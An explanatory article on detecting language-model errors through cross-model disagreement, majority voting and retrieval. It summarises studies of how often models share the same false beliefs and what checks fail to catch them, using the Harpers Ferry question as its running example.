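If a model always places Harpers Ferry in Virginia, its answers give no sign of uncertainty, but a second model might answer "West Virginia" and expose the error. If the second model has learned the same false association, however, its agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable. A second model's usefulness therefore depends on how often the two make the same mistake, as well as on how accurate each one is.

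### When models disagree

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, start with a model's own uncertainty, which is 1 minus the average similarity among its answers to a question. They then add a second term:

disagreement = average similarity among the model's own answers − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

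Suppose one model always answers "Virginia" and another always answers "West Virginia", and the similarity measure scores the two answers at 0.7. The first model's own uncertainty is zero, but the disagreement between the models is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If both models always answer "Virginia", the uncertainty and the disagreement are both zero.

In one study, researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew two answers from each model and compared the result with ten answers from a single model. Adding the disagreement between models to a model's own uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than its own uncertainty alone. Among the 5% of answers where a model varied least, the models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. This difference was smaller where the model's own answers varied more, so the other models helped most with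 errors that a model consistently repeated.

A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable the first model's words are under the second model. The score is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For example, the one-token answer "Virginia" scores 25 if the second model gives it a probability of 4%, and 1.25 if the probability is 80%.

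On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. A second model of similar size was enough. The advantage was less consistent on TriviaQA. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers, the AUROC was 0.77, while the same score calculated from Llama's own probabilities reached 0.89. Many of Llama's errors on TriviaQA were probably guesses, which can be detected from a model's own uncertainty.

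### The chance that both models accept a falsehood

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the cases that disagreement can't reveal. They had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims from five datasets were true. A false agreement occurs when two models accept the same false claim. Its rate, as a share of all false claims, is

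FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. The second term is then ρ × 0.300 × 0.218.

| Correlation ρ | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors that the other model exposes |
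|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5% | 0% |

The better model accepts only 5% of the false claims, so at most 5% can be accepted by both models. The overlap reaches 5% when the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better model accepts.

A more independent checker is not necessarily better. If we replaced the model that accepts 5% of false claims with one that accepts 8% but has a correlation of only 0.2, false agreement would be 2.4%, almost the same as before.

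Gorbett and colleagues measured each model's judgement in two ways, from the probability it gave to "Yes" and from probes on its hidden states. The models tended to favour "Yes" too readily, so the researchers adjusted the cut-off until both methods accepted the same share of claims. Using the "Yes" probabilities, both models in a pair then accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% using one kind of probe. The probes did better because they made fewer errors, not because their errors were more independent. Disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

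These averages cover more than learned facts, because three of the datasets include a passage or review in the claim, which a model can misread. The other two are closer to the Harpers Ferry question. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, both models in a pair accepted 21.0% of false claims. On Geometry of Truth, which has simple statements such as which country a city is in, typically fewer than 3% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Popular misconceptions are a much greater risk for this kind of check than simple facts, at least in these datasets.

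Using models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one kind of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it by this much should lower false agreement by about one percentage point. False agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than checking who developed the models.

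### Contradictions and consistent false beliefs

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without an answer key. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true.

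Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check detects the error. It misses the other four, where at least one model gives consistent answers.

Checking with a second model is likely to miss a learned false association. If both models have learned the false claim about Harpers Ferry, and not just a pairing of words, they will accept that the town is in Virginia today and reject the opposite. Their answers would follow the same pattern as if both models were right. The researchers prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions, because swapping which claim is true leaves every verdict unchanged.

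With the adjusted cut-off, the check detected 30 to 78% of the false agreements between models, depending on the dataset. On the three datasets with passages or reviews, 8 to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the check could prove only 2 to 11% of it false. TruthfulQA was left out because its right and wrong answers are not exact opposites.

The researchers also trained a detector on both models' hidden states to find the false claims among those that both models accepted. Its average AUROC was 0.82 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, but only 0.64 on a new one. About one in six of the tests on new datasets scored below chance, so using a detector trained on a different subject can be worse than using no detector.

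Adding the second model's hidden states didn't improve the detector. Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe benefited from a second model, but their verifier may often have had the right answer. Here, both models had accepted the false claim, so the second had less information to add. A simpler score, based on how close the less confident of the two truth probes was to its cut-off, reached 0.77 with one kind of probe, compared with 0.73 for the trained detector. This score needs no labels for shared errors, but training the probes still requires claims labelled true or false.

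### What a vote can't correct

With more than two models, a system can take the most common answer. *LLMs as a Jury* describes such a panel with three quantities: the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and a shared-misconception rate s. When a model is wrong, it gives the same popular wrong answer as other mistaken models with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer of its own.

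For a panel of M models, the probability that all of them give the same wrong answer is

floor = s^M × P(all M are wrong)

The probability that all M models are wrong is the product of ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j) for j from 0 to M − 1, where a is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and k = 1/ρ − 1. If four models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then k is 1 and the probability is 0.2/1 × 1.2/2 × 2.2/3 × 3.2/4, or 7.0%. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.16%.

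The floor then depends heavily on s, rising from 0.4% at s = 0.5 to 4.6% at s = 0.9. No voting rule can correct these errors, and the panel's agreement can't be used to detect them.

The paper measured the floor for Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. It was zero on 60 AIME problems, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with ten options per question. The predicted floor for MMLU-Pro was 41% assuming a single popular wrong answer, and 15.5% allowing several.

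The 3.0% for GPQA is low partly because it is a share of all the questions, and the panel was rarely unanimous. When it was, its answer was graded correct only 76.9% of the time. That is about six errors in 26 unanimous answers, though two of the six were grading mistakes.

Adding models makes a unanimous error less likely, but it can make a wrong majority more likely if each model is wrong more often than right. Suppose the correct answer is "West Virginia," but each model independently answers "Virginia" 60% of the time and "West Virginia" 40%. Four models will all answer "Virginia" about 13% of the time. Twenty-one models will almost never be unanimous, but the majority will choose "Virginia" about 83% of the time.

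A related limit applies to any system that picks one of its models' answers, whether by voting or by trying to send each question to the most suitable model. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models are wrong on the same share β of questions, the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. Pairwise comparisons can therefore understate how often a whole panel fails, although with only 17 cases, a few errors in the answer key would noticeably change the measured rate.

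Chen counts a question as a shared failure even if the models give different wrong answers. Voting can't produce the right answer in that case, but the disagreement can still warn a user. If all the models have learned the same false association, the user gets no such warning.

### Where consensus helps

The strongest evidence for combining models comes from Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*. They formed teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and tested the teams on 11 sets of questions about reasoning and general or specialist knowledge. Each team gave about 40 answers per question in total, which the researchers compared with the same number from each member alone.

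They report results for 586 teams of strong, similarly accurate models.

| Compared with | Average change in accuracy | Average change in AUROC | Teams with higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's best member | +1.3% | +1.8% | 92% |
| The team's median member | +3.7% | +5.6% | 99% |

The AUROC measures how well semantic entropy across the whole team's answers detected errors. The gains over the best member were small, but people often don't know in advance which model will be best. Gains were more reliable in teams of stronger models. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model's wrong answers tend to be more consistent, which leaves more errors for other models to expose. The results are averages over all questions, so they don't show how many self-consistent errors the teams corrected.

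Comparing answers from different models works much better for mathematics than for factual questions with one well-known wrong answer, because models that get a mathematics problem wrong usually give different wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, taking the most common of 32 answers from one model solved 43.3% of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, while using one answer from each of four different models solved 70.0%. On MATH-500, a larger set, all four models agreed on 85% of problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right.

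A majority vote can also discard a correct answer from the best model. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to choose among the answers of three small models, based on features such as how similar the answers were and how accurate each model had been. Majority vote was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the best single model, while the program was 4.6 points more accurate than that model. The program needed about 3,200 questions with known answers, and the test had only 800.

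A second model can also help with review. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh Opus review and one review by a different model together found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from the outside model's ability rather than from using two different models. A weaker outside model was no better than the original one. The errors were planted, so the result is weak evidence about false facts that both models learned in training.

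### Checking against documents

Because a document's text doesn't depend on any model's weights, it can correct an error that every model shares. In retrieval, a program searches the web or another collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. If a passage says that Harpers Ferry became part of West Virginia in 1863, the model can take the answer from the passage instead of recalling it.

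Checking against an outside source can work very well when the prompt contains the right text, as in the TrapQA tests with scientists' profiles. Finding the right text is harder, which may be why methods that supply outside knowledge corrected few of the persistent errors in the rephrasing test by Kim, Gal and colleagues.

A search can return a page about someone else with the same name. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a system for merging facts about the same person that confused Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a sixteenth-century Duke of Urbino, with a namesake who became Holy Roman Empress a century later. A search for the name alone could likewise lead a checker to compare a claim about one woman with an accurate page about the other.

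Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested shared names and false documents together. Their 500 ambiguous questions come with an average of 5.5 documents each, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and 1.7 are false or irrelevant. In one example, the documents correctly give 1963 as the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born and 1956 for a professor with the same name, but a false document gives 1998. The system should report both correct years, identify the person each belongs to, and leave out 1998.

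The best existing method, using Llama 3.3 70B, had an exact-match score of only 32.6%. All the existing methods did worse as the number of documents supporting each answer became more uneven. The paper's method gives each document to a separate copy of the model and has the copies debate their answers, so that one document about the professor isn't outweighed by several about the player. With Llama 3.3 70B, it improved accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points on FaithEval, a separate test that includes false documents. It also helped on the 500 mixed questions, but many answers were still wrong.

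The researchers created the false documents by replacing the right answer in real pages with a plausible wrong one. The models probably had not learned these errors beforehand. A page that repeats a common misconception is probably more dangerous, because the model may have learned the same misconception in training.

The formula for false agreement also applies when the second checker is a retrieved page. If the model learned its error from the same web pages that the search returns, the model's errors and the pages' errors could be highly correlated. For example, a search for "vegetative electron microscopy" could return papers that contain the phrase and seem to confirm that the technique exists.

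A model can give a wrong answer even when the page it retrieves is correct. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists cases where a model relies on its memory instead of the documents, misreads them, or confuses past and present. A model can also treat missing information as evidence that something didn't happen. When someone asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the system replied that the company had raised nothing, but the documents didn't cover fundraising. Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieval helps but can make answers less consistent when the prompt changes.

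For Harpers Ferry, the search should use the question rather than the model's answer. Searching for "Harpers Ferry, Virginia" would favour pages that pair the two names, including accurate reports from 1859. The checker also needs to know what period each page describes and whether several pages copied the same source. A current National Park Service page would be better evidence of which state the town is in than a dozen travel sites that copy one another.
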